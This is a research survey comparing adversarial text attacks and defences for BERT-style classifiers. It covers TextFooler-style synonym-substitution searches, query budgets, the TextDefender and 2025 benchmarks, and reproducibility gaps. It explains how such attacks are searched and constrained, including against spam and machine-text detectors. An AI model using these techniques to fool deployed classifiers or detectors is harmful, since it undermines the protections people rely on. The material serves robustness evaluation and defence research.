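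*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), a broader benchmark with similar findings, compared search methods in three fixed search spaces, each combining a synonym source with a set of constraints. The synonyms came from a vector space like TextFooler's, from WordNet, or from HowNet, a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning. All similarity thresholds were 0.9. Yoo and colleagues also corrected two earlier attacks, the genetic attack and PSO, whose original code did not check whether combining two altered texts produced one that still met the constraints.

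No search can try everything. If a text has *W* words and each has *T* possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with ten replacements each, that is about 7 × 10^20. The methods differ in how they cut this down:

- Ranked greedy search, as in TextFooler, ranks the words once and then works down the list. Its cost grows in proportion to *W* × *T*.
- Plain greedy search tries every replacement at every position, keeps the best, and starts again. Its cost grows with *W*² × *T*.
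- Beam search does the same but keeps the best *b* texts at each round instead of one, so it costs about *b* times as much.
- The genetic attack and PSO evolve a population of 60 texts for up to 20 rounds.

The results below are for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search method | Vector space | WordNet | HowNet |
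|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy, random order | 29.9 / 61 | 53.9 / 118 | 72.3 / 279 |
| Ranked greedy, by deletion (TextFooler's) | 33.7 / 189 | 54.3 / 238 | 91.9 / 364 |
| Ranked greedy, PWWS | 35.3 / 259 | 58.2 / 395 | 95.1 / 1,300 |
| Plain greedy | 39.5 / 810 | 63.2 / 1,480 | 93.2 / 3,668 |
| Beam search, *b* = 8 | 42.7 / 5,546 | 67.3 / 9,674 | 95.6 / 19,810 |
| Genetic | 37.6 / 5,098 | 62.1 / 8,257 | 89.3 / 11,015 |
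| PSO | 47.2 / 20,279 | 74.9 / 28,971 | 96.6 / 62,346 |

Within a column, the success rates of the best and worst searches differ by 17 to 24 points. Moving along a row from the vector space to HowNet raises the same search's success rate by 42 to 60 points. The genetic search beats TextFooler's ranking in 14 of the paper's 15 settings, which agrees with the re-evaluation. However, it uses more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 settings and has a higher success rate in only one.

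Yoo and colleagues also measured success under every query budget up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranked searches lead when the budget is small, and plain greedy and beam search overtake them as it grows. The population searches lag behind. On SNLI, whose texts are very short, the ranked searches lose their early lead because ranking the words doesn't save enough queries to make up for those it uses. The paper recommends beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for longer ones, or beam search or PSO if the number of queries doesn't matter.

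A budget can therefore decide which attack looks strongest, and a less thorough search can make a model look safer than it is. On MR with HowNet synonyms, greedy search with TextFooler's ranking fooled BERT on 53.6% of reviews, while PSO fooled it on 82.4%. For well over a quarter of the reviews, the greedy search missed an adversarial example that met the constraints. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on accuracy under an exhaustive search, and with greedy attacks that limit can be far too high.

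### What follows for defences

These experiments can identify which part of an attack causes a gain, but they can't rank defences because nearly all the attacked models were undefended. Morris and colleagues did test the simplest defence, retraining with adversarial examples added. From the 9,595 training reviews in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the adjusted attack produced 825. The researchers trained BERT on the original data and on each enlarged set, five times each from different random starts, and attacked 1,000 test reviews. They found no significant change in robustness from either enlarged set.

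Jin and colleagues had reported a gain of about seven points from the same defence. Robustness varied considerably between random starts and even between passes over the same data, so the re-evaluation suggests that they may have trained one model per training set and happened to get a good one. If so, a seven-point gain from a single training run is weak evidence for any defence.

The null result applies to adding one fixed batch of attacked texts. In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues instead trained an LSTM on 3,000 sentences from SST-2, replacing the training texts with attacked versions and regenerating these as the model changed. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. The two experiments also used different models and datasets, so they don't show that regenerating the texts caused the different result.

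Stricter constraints also make defences harder to compare. If BERT starts at about 86% accuracy on film reviews and the adjusted attack succeeds on 10.6% of its correct answers, its accuracy under attack is still about 77% with no defence. A perfect defence could add only nine points, so telling two good defences apart would take several thousand texts. Loose constraints leave more room for defences to differ, but many of the altered texts no longer mean the same as the originals. A year later, TextDefender set common limits on attacks in one attempt at a compromise.

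### The toolkits in 2026

TextAttack is still available, and version 0.3.11 appeared in August 2026. Before that, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, nobody had updated the main code between July 2024 and April 2025. Of the 21 attack recipes that TextAttack lists, 18 come from papers published in 2020 or earlier. The exceptions are A2T (2021), a greedy synonym attack designed for use in training; Bad Characters (2021), which uses invisible and look-alike characters; and LEAP (2023), a variant of PSO. Testing a defence against the whole list therefore covers few attack ideas from the past five years.

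A recipe's name doesn't fix its behaviour either, because the code behind it changes. According to TextAttack's *Releases* page, the component that takes replacement words from BERT's predictions tried the least likely words first until this was corrected. The page also lists changes to TextBugger's default settings, a revision that brought the faster genetic attack into line with its paper, and a fix for a bug that made average query counts too low. Readers therefore can't repeat an attack exactly if a paper gives only the recipe's name.

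OpenAttack, the other main toolkit, covers a wider range of attacks, including attacks that change whole sentences and attacks that use only the predicted class. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) describes it as more flexible than TextAttack, which has a stricter architecture. OpenAttack's development is harder to date, but the Linux distribution openEuler packages version 2.1.1, according to its *python openattack* file, and researchers still used the toolkit in 2026 for the S-GBT experiments.

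TextAttack's maintainers advise against comparing its recipes directly, because their constraints differ. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) made such a comparison in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. They used TextAttack to build GAversary, a new genetic attack, and tested it against A2T and against BAE, an attack that takes replacement words from BERT. On film reviews, GAversary cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6% and A2T to 44.3%. But GAversary has no constraint on part of speech or similarity, and it changed 21% of the words, compared with 13% for BAE and 14% for A2T. The larger drop in accuracy could come from GAversary's search, its source of replacements or the missing constraints. Running its search with BAE's transformation and constraints would isolate the effect of the search.

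## The TextDefender comparison of eleven defences

The TextAttack experiments mostly kept the model fixed and varied the attack. Li and colleagues instead varied the defence in TextDefender, which they presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2021. They trained BERT with eleven defences, ten from earlier papers and one of their own, and attacked each version with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack under the same limits. On AG News, the best defence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 51.5%.

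### Four limits on the attacker

| Limit | Value | How it was chosen | AG News item of 44 words | IMDB review of 208 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | At least 0.84 | Copied from TextFooler | – | – |
| Synonyms per word | At most 50 | Raised until accuracy almost stopped falling | 50 | 50 |
| Words changed | At most 30% (AG News) or 10% (IMDB) | Same procedure | 13 words | 20 words |
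| Queries | At most 50 × text length | Estimated cost of a greedy search | 2,200 | 10,400 |

The two text lengths are dataset averages. IMDB has the lower percentage because its reviews are much longer, but an attacker can still change more words in a review than in a news item.

The similarity limit needs some care, because 0.84 is easy to misread. Li and colleagues describe it as a cosine similarity. But Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, a later defence paper that adopts the TextDefender limits, derive the number from the angle θ between the two sentence vectors:

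similarity = 1 − θ/π

An angle of 0.5 radians gives an angular similarity of 0.84 and a cosine of 0.878, the threshold that *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) gives for the original TextFooler. A check rebuilt with a cosine threshold of 0.84 is therefore slightly looser. In either form, the limit came from earlier work, and Morris and colleagues had already found that many texts that pass it no longer mean the same to human readers.

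To choose a limit on the number of synonyms per word, Li and colleagues ran five greedy attacks on undefended BERT and raised the limit step by step. Accuracy hardly fell beyond 50 synonyms. In this trial, most of the attacks took their synonyms from GloVe vectors, which reflect how often words occur together. In the main tests, TextFooler used counter-fitted vectors, which are GloVe vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The trial therefore doesn't show exactly how the limit affects the attack used in the main tests. The choice still looks reasonable for an undefended model. When Formento and colleagues varied the same limit for TextFooler on one-sentence film reviews, undefended BERT's accuracy was 75.8% with one synonym per word, 33.8% with ten, 13.8% with 50 and 12.0% with 100.

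The query limit probably stopped few attacks, since 50 times the text length covers nearly everything a greedy attack can try with 50 replacements per word. The highest average number of queries in the main tests was 662 on AG News and 2,372 on IMDB, less than a third of the limit for an average text. The limit's main effect was to exclude the genetic attack and PSO, which Li and colleagues tried beforehand and found slow and weak within the limit.

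### A rule about synonyms

DNE, ASCC and SAFER all need a list of synonyms for training. Earlier papers had allowed them to use the attacker's list. Li and colleagues prevented this by building the attacker's list from counter-fitted vectors and the defender's from plain GloVe vectors.

The separation is only partial. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appear in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's list covers 73% of the defender's synonyms. Formento and colleagues compared the same two sources and found an average overlap of 10.4%, but they divided the number of shared synonyms by the number of distinct synonyms across both lists. Both figures can be right if the lists differ in length. Suppose a defender lists eight synonyms for a word, an attacker lists 50, and six are on both lists. The attacker's list then covers 75% of the defender's synonyms,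 while the overlap is 6/52, or 11.5%.

Data augmentation was exempt from the rule, because it only works if the defender knows the attack in advance.

### Results by family

The table gives accuracy in percent. MixADA is augmentation that also blends pairs of training examples. The row for embedding-trained models gives the range for PGD-K, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT. FreeLB++ is the team's own variant.

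| Defence | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
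| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| Embedding-trained | 94.7–95.1 | 24.8–31.8 | 39.4–45.0 | 92.0–93.2 | 19.2–29.4 | 11.3–21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

With 1,000 attacked texts per dataset, gaps of less than about four points between two defences are best treated as ties.

Augmentation doubled accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On IMDB it added only nine points under TextFooler and made no clear difference under BERT-Attack, probably because the added texts cover an even smaller share of the possible alterations when the originals are long. MixADA was meant to widen that coverage, but it never clearly beat plain augmentation, and on AG News under TextBugger it did worse (36.4% against 43.3%).

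DNE and ASCC, the two defences that train on the region spanned by a word's synonyms, each gained about nine points under TextFooler on AG News. This was less than augmentation, which had the advantage of using knowledge of the attack. ASCC also lost the most accuracy on unaltered text, more than four points on IMDB. DNE was much more robust than ASCC on IMDB, particularly under BERT-Attack.

SAFER and RanMASK are the two certified defences, but the scores here measure accuracy under particular attacks, not provable robustness. Neither is better overall. Under TextFooler, RanMASK leads by six points on AG News, while SAFER leads by more than 17 on IMDB. RanMASK's AG News score came from hiding 90% of the words, leaving the classifier only four or five words in each copy of an average news item. With 5% hidden, its accuracy under TextFooler was 21.5%, barely above that of undefended BERT.

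On IMDB under BERT-Attack, the three defences that average over random versions of a text (DNE, SAFER and RanMASK) kept accuracies between 27.0% and 38.5%, while the other seven published defences kept at most 21.7%. Li and colleagues attribute much of the certified defences' robustness to this averaging.

The four published embedding-trained methods withstood every attack better than undefended BERT, and none had lower clean accuracy, though InfoBERT only tied with BERT on IMDB at 92.0%. FreeLB++ ranked first under TextFooler on both datasets, but not under BERT-Attack on AG News.

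### What the attacker's synonym set was worth

Li and colleagues measured the effect of their rule by retraining SAFER, DNE and ASCC on AG News with the attacker's synonyms. Undefended BERT's accuracy was 19.1% under TextFooler and 23.5% under TextBugger.

| Defence | TextFooler: attacker's set | TextFooler: separate set | TextBugger: attacker's set | TextBugger: separate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
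| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

SAFER, DNE and ASCC each lost more than half of their gain under TextFooler when they could no longer use the attacker's synonym set. Under TextBugger, the loss ranged from 35% of the gain for ASCC to 75% for DNE.

This considerably weakens the earlier claims. Zhou and colleagues had reported that DNE beat other recent defences "by a significant margin", using a synonym list they took from the genetic attack. Three of them later joined the TextDefender team, so hostility from rivals is unlikely to explain the lower score. If DNE alone had kept the attacker's synonym set, it would have come second of the eleven defences on AG News under TextFooler. Without the set it came ninth, although the scores from fifth to tenth place are too close to rank reliably.

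The same comparison shows how much augmentation gained from its exemption from the rule. Its 38.6% is ten points higher than the scores of DNE and ASCC when they follow the rule. When the other defences also know the attacker's synonyms, augmentation only ties with ASCC and scores below DNE and SAFER.

However, some of the loss may come from the poor quality of GloVe synonyms rather than from ignorance of the attacker's list. Plain GloVe vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together, including antonyms and pairs such as "east" and "west". A defender who had never seen the attacker's list could still choose a better source. The poor synonyms may matter little on AG News, since replacing a word with its opposite rarely changes the topic of a news item. They should matter more for film reviews, and ASCC's large loss of clean accuracy on IMDB would fit that explanation. But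 Li and colleagues ran the ablation only on AG News, and they did not try a good synonym list that was different from the attacker's.

Li and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy for only three defences and one pair of synonym lists, and results from SemRoDe suggest that changing the synonym source doesn't always lower accuracy so much. SemRoDe trains a model to give attacked texts output vectors similar to those of the originals. On AG News, a BERT trained this way on TextFooler's alterations kept 69.4% accuracy under TextFooler. Accuracy under the same attack was 67.8% after training on TextBugger's alterations, which used plain GloVe synonyms, and 68.0% after training on BERT-Attack's. It was only 35.0% after training on PWWS's, but that model also did worse than undefended BERT under PWWS itself, so the training had probably failed.

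### How fair was the comparison?

The comparison was least even in how it tuned the defences. Li and colleagues took the settings for the published defences from the original papers, some of which had chosen them to improve accuracy on ordinary text. For FreeLB++, they picked the number of training steps separately for each dataset, 30 for AG News and 10 for IMDB, after plotting accuracy under the same three attacks that appear in the results. They also write that they tuned all settings on a development set, which is hard to reconcile with taking the published defences' settings entirely from other papers.

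In a later experiment, Formento and colleagues found that InfoBERT did not become robust at its usual learning rate for the inner training steps, so they raised that rate and more than doubled the number of steps. On AG News under TextFooler, their InfoBERT kept 49.2% and their FreeLB++ 52.8%, a gap of 3.6 points, compared with almost 20 in the TextDefender results. Retuning may not account for all of the change, because the undefended models differed too, but the result suggests that a ranking based on default settings could easily change with tuning.

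TextDefender's choice of datasets also made some defences look better. It used AG News items, which are mostly long enough to carry several clues to their topic, and IMDB reviews, which are longer still, but no dataset of single sentences. When Formento and colleagues added texts altered by TextFooler to BERT's training data, accuracy under that attack rose by 21 points on AG News and seven on SST-2. On MR it fell by two points, which is within sampling error. This difference between datasets reconciles the large gain in TextDefender with the null result that Morris and colleagues had found on MR. One possible reason for it is the amount of data, since a tenth of the AG News training set is 12,000 texts and a tenth of MR's is only 850. FreeLB++ showed a similar pattern, with gains of 22 points on AG News, five on SST-2 and three on MR.

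The TextDefender comparison tested the defences only on BERT. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested five of them on both BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pre-training. On AG News under TextFooler, the five BERT versions ranged from 41.2% to 54.6%. The RoBERTa versions ranged only from 48.9% to 54.2%, so there was much less reason to choose one defence over another.

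None of the attacks was adapted to the defence it faced. This matters most for defences that add randomness. TextFooler ranks each word by the change in score from a single query, and some of that change may be noise. An attacker who knew about the noise could repeat each query and average the answers. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own randomised defence, but they did not test it that way either. Changing the search method can also make an attack stronger. SemRoDe's accuracy on MR was about 39% under TextFooler's ranked search, but only 27% to 28% under plain greedy or beam search.

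The limits favour defenders, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They restrict the share of changed words because attacks without a limit are too hard for defences to resist, and they call massive numbers of queries unfair to defenders. The way they set the limit on synonyms also favours defenders, though less obviously. They chose the point where attacks on *undefended* BERT stopped improving, but attacks on a defended model may keep improving beyond it. In the SemRoDe experiments, when the limit rose from 50 to 100 synonyms, undefended BERT lost 1.8 points and the defended model lost 6.8, so the measured benefit of the defence shrank from 25.6 points to 20.6.

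The comparison leaves out running time. Hoang and colleagues timed BERT on the IMDB test set at 75 seconds without a defence, about 1,750 seconds with RanMASK and about 1,770 with SAFER. A defence that makes predictions more than 20 times slower has to be much better than the alternatives to be worth using, and neither RanMASK nor SAFER was much better on AG News.

### Do later runs agree?

Other researchers soon adopted parts of the protocol. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), for instance, uses the same three attacks and the same four measures. Three later papers allow a direct check because they report TextFooler results for BERT on AG News with a 30% limit on changed words. Hoang and colleagues copied all the TextDefender limits. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, kept the limit on changed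 words but did not change TextFooler's query budget, and averaged over three training runs. Formento and colleagues used the TextDefender limits with 500 texts instead of 1,000.

| Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | Li and colleagues | Hoang and colleagues | Raman and colleagues | Formento and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.1 | 36.8 | 37.5 | 30.4 |
| Augmentation | 38.6 | – | – | 51.6 |
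| MixADA | 37.5 | – | 41.8 | – |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 41.2 | – | – |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.7 | – | – |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 54.6 | – | – |
| InfoBERT | 31.8 | 47.5 | 44.0 | 49.2 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | – | 43.5 | 52.8 |

Undefended BERT scored 11 to 18 points higher in the later papers than in 2021, a gap far too large to be sampling error. Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain it either, because the undefended score varied by only about 0.7 points across the three runs by Raman and colleagues. The attack code, the training recipe or both must have differed in ways that the four limits do not cover.

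The gains agree much better, at least between the two groups that used identical limits. RanMASK gained 18.8 points over its own undefended model in the TextDefender results and 17.8 in those of Hoang and colleagues. InfoBERT gained 12.7 and 10.7, SAFER 12.7 and 9.9, and ASCC 9.1 and 4.4. RanMASK gained the most of these four and ASCC the least in both sets of results. The gains for MixADA agree less well, at 18.4 points in 2021 and 4.3 in the results of Raman and colleagues. FreeLB++ gained from 6 to 32 points across the three papers that tested it.

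On IMDB the pattern is almost reversed. Under TextFooler, Hoang and colleagues measured 11.9% for undefended BERT, close to the 10.3% measured in 2021, and 16.9% for ASCC, compared with 19.4%. But SAFER's score rose from 39.5% to 50.5% and RanMASK's from 22.0% to 35.8%. Both scores depend on how many random copies the classifier uses and how it combines them, so a difference in either could explain the increases.

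Attacks called BERT-Attack differed widely in strength between papers. Undefended BERT on AG News kept 27.2% accuracy in the TextDefender results, 46.5% in Hoang and colleagues' results, 45.8% in Formento and colleagues' and 78.1% in Raman and colleagues'. The last figure is so high because Raman and colleagues stopped the attack after 100 queries, as it was slow, whereas Li and colleagues had needed 339 on average. Ranking the words in an average news item takes nearly half of those 100 queries.

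Later papers have treated the rule about synonyms differently. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, applied it more strictly and compared only defences that use no synonym list. However, they dropped the TextDefender limits and ran TextAttack's default settings. Their table gives undefended BERT 24.5% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, higher than the 10.3% that Li and colleagues found with a limit on changed words, although removing a limit should make an attack stronger. Formento and colleagues tested both with and without a shared source of synonyms, reasoning that defenders also need protection against attacks they already know. In *Less is More* (2023), all the defences train with the same substitution set "for fair comparison". This makes the defences comparable with one another, whereas the TextDefender rule was meant to stop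 them from having an unrealistic advantage over the attacker.

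## The 2025 comparison across more tasks and models

TextDefender compared defences on one model and two datasets of fairly long texts. Wang and Lin thought this too narrow, and in 2025 they tested eight defences on four models and six datasets, from film reviews to common-sense questions. Training at a high temperature did much better than the other defences on three of the datasets and only slightly better on the other three.

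### Datasets, models and what was left out

SST-2 and MR contain single sentences from film reviews. The task in MRPC is to classify whether two sentences from news articles mean the same thing, and in SciTail whether one sentence follows from another. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense, with three and five possible answers per question respectively. The model scores each answer separately and selects the one with the highest score.

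Wang and Lin tested the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (109 to 184 million parameters) and BGE-M3, a newer model with 567 million parameters that turns texts into vectors. They attacked whole test sets with TextFooler and TextBugger at TextAttack's default settings. For SIQA and CSQA, they attacked only RoBERTa, using only TextFooler, and ran the attacks on the validation sets because the test sets are not public. They chose each model's learning rate by its validation accuracy, so on these two datasets they tuned and tested on the same questions.

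The 2025 comparison includes only defences that need no synonym list, because a defender can't know the attacker's synonyms. It also leaves out defences that need a particular architecture, because a method tied to one type of network may not carry over to sentence pairs or multiple-choice questions. These criteria rule out DNE, ASCC and SAFER, but not RanMASK or FreeLB++. Those two had done well in 2021 without a synonym list, but neither is among the eight defences compared. Three of the eight are embedding-trained (PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT), and the other five are regularisation methods.

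Wang and Lin left out generative models because the ones they tried had lower clean accuracy and because results depend on how the prompt is worded. The figures they report weaken the accuracy argument. Given five worked examples, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 98% on SST-2, above DeBERTa's 95.22%, though it scored only 76% on MRPC, against BERT's 84.40%. The ChatGPT figures come from another paper and are all even whole numbers, so they may rest on as few as 50 texts per dataset. The comparison is also uneven, since the encoders had been fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples and the generative models had only a prompt.

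### How the regularisation methods work

Standard label smoothing takes a share α of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all *K* classes. The target is then 1 − α + α/*K* for the correct class and α/*K* for each of the others. With two classes and α = 0.2, the targets are 90% and 10%.

The adversarial variant, as first defined for images, gives all of α to the class to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability, because that raises the loss most. With two classes and a correctly classified text, this equals ordinary smoothing at twice the strength. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) had reported that smoothing helps against attacks both with and without access to the network, on texts like the training data and on texts from other sources.

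Flooding-X keeps the training loss *L* from settling below a preset level *b* by replacing it with

|L − b| + b

Above *b* nothing changes. Below *b* the slope reverses, and training pushes the loss back up.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, proposed training at a high temperature, which Wang and Lin call TTSO. If the model's raw scores are s_1 to s_K, the probability of class *c* is

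p_c = exp(s_c / T) / Σ_k exp(s_k / T)

If the raw scores are 4 and 0, the model gives the first class a probability of 98% at *T* = 1, but only 60% at *T* = 10. The loss stays high, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. To reach 98% at *T* = 10, the gap has to grow from 4 to 40. If the model then skips the division by 10 at test time, a gap of 40 makes it nearly certain, and extreme confidence can itself make an attack's search fail. Accuracy under attack alone isn't enough to tell how much of TTSO's gain comes from this.

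TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own variant, adjusts the temperature for each text:

T = T_base + α · H(p), where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Here α is a scaling factor, unrelated to the α in label smoothing. The entropy *H* is zero when the model is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely, so uncertain texts get a higher temperature. (One passage in the paper describes the opposite rule, but the formula and the later discussion match the one given here.) With the paper's settings of T_base = 10 and α = 0.5, the adjustment is tiny. For two classes, *H* is at most ln 2 (about 0.69), so *T* only ranges from 10 to about 10.35.

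### Results

The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack in percent. The row for embedding-trained models gives the range for PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT.

| Defence | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, TextBugger | MR, TextFooler | MRPC, TextFooler | SciTail, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.59 | 28.08 | 3.94 | 2.32 | 44.45 |
| Embedding-trained | 8.57–10.71 | 31.80–34.32 | 6.66–12.85 | 8.70–11.48 | 47.04–52.21 |
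| Flooding-X | 11.64 | 30.37 | 5.44 | 7.48 | 49.62 |
| Label smoothing | 12.25 | 39.21 | 13.60 | 6.32 | 48.02 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.54 | 39.37 | 11.07 | 5.97 | 50.80 |
| TTSO | 41.63 | 50.85 | 35.27 | 41.62 | 52.02 |
| TTSO++ | 43.27 | 53.27 | 38.09 | 42.49 | 54.47 |

Label smoothing roughly doubled BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler, but that accuracy was very low to begin with. Neither version of label smoothing is consistently better. On SST-2, the adversarial version scored 12 points higher than the other with RoBERTa but more than six points lower with DeBERTa.

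Flooding-X looks good in this table only because the table shows results for BERT. Under TextFooler, it did better than no defence in eight of the 16 combinations of the first four datasets and all four models, tied in one and did worse in seven. Four of the eight improvements were with BERT. Wang and Lin suggest that Flooding-X fails because it treats every training example alike.

TTSO++ raised accuracy under TextFooler by 34 to 48 points on SST-2, MR and MRPC with every model tested, while clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 points. On SciTail the gain was only 9 to 11 points, and the lead over TAVAT with BERT (54.47% to 52.21%) is within sampling error. The gains were smaller still on the commonsense questions, where RoBERTa's accuracy under attack rose from 57.98% to 63.01% on SIQA and from 48.24% to 50.89% on CSQA. The CSQA gain is also within sampling error.

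TTSO++ beat TTSO in all 32 comparisons on the first four datasets, which is too consistent to be luck. Yet it is hard to see how raising the temperature from 10 to at most 10.35 could add as many as four points. Either such a small adjustment has a larger effect than expected, or the two methods differed in some other way, such as how carefully the final models were selected.

The regularisation methods also add much less training time. Training RoBERTa with an embedding-space method took 2.2 to 10.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, because each update first needs several steps to find the worst shift. The regularisation methods typically took about 1.1 times as long, and never more than 1.3 times.

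Tuning was uneven, as it had been in 2021. Wang and Lin tried five strengths of label smoothing but ran the embedding-space methods at TextDefender's default settings, with five steps per update.

### Why the numbers don't line up with those of 2021

Undefended BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News in the TextDefender results, and 6.59% on SST-2 in the 2025 comparison. The difference is weak evidence about BERT itself, because the attack settings and datasets differ. Unlike TextDefender's attacks, TextAttack's default TextFooler has no limit on changed words or queries. Its sentence-similarity check skips many single-sentence reviews but hardly any news items. The sentiment of a one-sentence review may also depend on one or two words.

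Results on MR give a rough idea of the caps' effect. Undefended BERT kept 13.8% accuracy in the capped test by Formento and colleagues and 3.94% in Wang and Lin's uncapped test. The two models were not identical, so the ten-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the caps.

Subtracting the undefended score doesn't solve the problem, because a defence's gain also depends on the dataset, as the uneven results for FreeLB++ showed. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT appear in both rankings, but we can't use them to work out whether FreeLB++, which beat them in 2021, is better than TTSO++, which beat them in 2025.

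### Removing the dominant direction

The PURE experiments, also from 2025 and with the same first author, Wang, use the same measures and add the PWWS attack. They compare PURE with nine other defences, including DNE and SAFER, on six classification datasets, and with two of those defences on SIQA and CSQA.

PURE adds a step between BERT's last layer and the classifier. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), it stacks their vectors into a matrix *X* with *n* rows, finds the direction v_1 that accounts for most of the matrix, and subtracts it:

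X ← X − (X v_1) v_1ᵀ

A second step, with no trainable parameters, adjusts the remaining vectors based on one another before averaging them. The reasoning is that the dominant direction mostly reflects very common words, and that an attacker can exploit a space in which one direction outweighs the rest.

PURE had the highest accuracy under attack in 15 of 18 comparisons on the classification datasets. On SST-2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.32% to 30.37%. Removing the dominant direction accounts for only part of this gain. That step alone raised accuracy to 10.27%, and the second step alone raised it to 16.09%.

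Another part of the gain comes from randomness. To save time, Wang and colleagues approximate the dominant direction with a method that starts from random numbers. When they used the exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.37% to 24.49% on SST-2 and from 17.22% to 3.86% on MRPC. Undefended BERT kept 2.32% on MRPC. They suggest that the randomness makes attacks harder to construct. But the exact version also lost six points of clean accuracy on MRPC, so the MRPC model may have trained badly.

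The comparison omits TTSO and TTSO++, although it used the same attack software and settings as Wang and Lin's benchmark, and the undefended BERT models scored almost the same on SST-2 in both papers. Across the two papers, TTSO++ outperforms PURE under TextFooler by about 13 points on SST-2, 12 on MR and 25 on MRPC, but these leads are meaningful only to the extent that TTSO++'s gains are real.

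The overlap between the papers also shows how much a defence's score can change when a team trains it again. Both papers use TextFooler to attack all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences, so differences in the scores do not come from sampling different texts.

| BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler (%) | Wang and Lin | PURE experiments |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.59 | 6.32 |
| PGD | 8.73 | 12.63 |
| FreeLB | 8.57 | 10.76 |
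| TAVAT | 10.71 | 12.19 |
| Flooding-X | 11.64 | 4.12 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.54 | 18.07 |

Flooding-X went from five points above the undefended model to two below it. Some of these shifts may reflect different training settings rather than chance, but either way a lead of less than about eight points in one of these tables is weak evidence. The commonsense results agree even less. In the PURE experiments, TextFooler cut undefended BERT's accuracy on SIQA to 3.68%, whereas Wang and Lin's undefended RoBERTa had kept 57.98%. The two models differ much less on film reviews. TextFooler used 42 queries per question in the PURE experiments and 16 in Wang and Lin's, so it probably had more text to alter in the PURE experiments.

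### Decoder models and newer benchmarks

No 2026 benchmark seems to repeat Wang and Lin's design, and researchers still evaluate new defences with their own tests. Dang and Ma (2026), in *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, report the best robustness so far on three datasets. *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2026) reports beating the best existing defences on four datasets and under four attacks. The S-GBT experiments by Bouri and colleagues use none of Wang and Lin's datasets or attacks.

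Some comparisons are narrower. *destroR* (2025) is a benchmark for Bangla, with attacks that paraphrase whole sentences as well as attacks that swap words. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) compares defences for detectors of machine-written text, and it includes RanMASK, which Wang and Lin had left out. A2T, a greedy synonym attack, succeeded 45.47% of the time against an undefended detector, 11.22% against one defended with RanMASK and 54.64% against one defended with TAVAT.

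Decoder models, the type behind chatbots, can also serve as classifiers after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5 with fewer than a billion parameters. On SST-2 it kept 5.66% accuracy under TextFooler, no better than BERT. PURE raised this to only 9.06%, or 13.18% when it removed three directions instead of one. Larger models are not always more robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool on a spam-detection task than one with 124 million. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) found that limits on the attacker also matter for prompted models such as LLaMA-3-8B, with attacks succeeding more often when they may change more words and try more synonyms per word.

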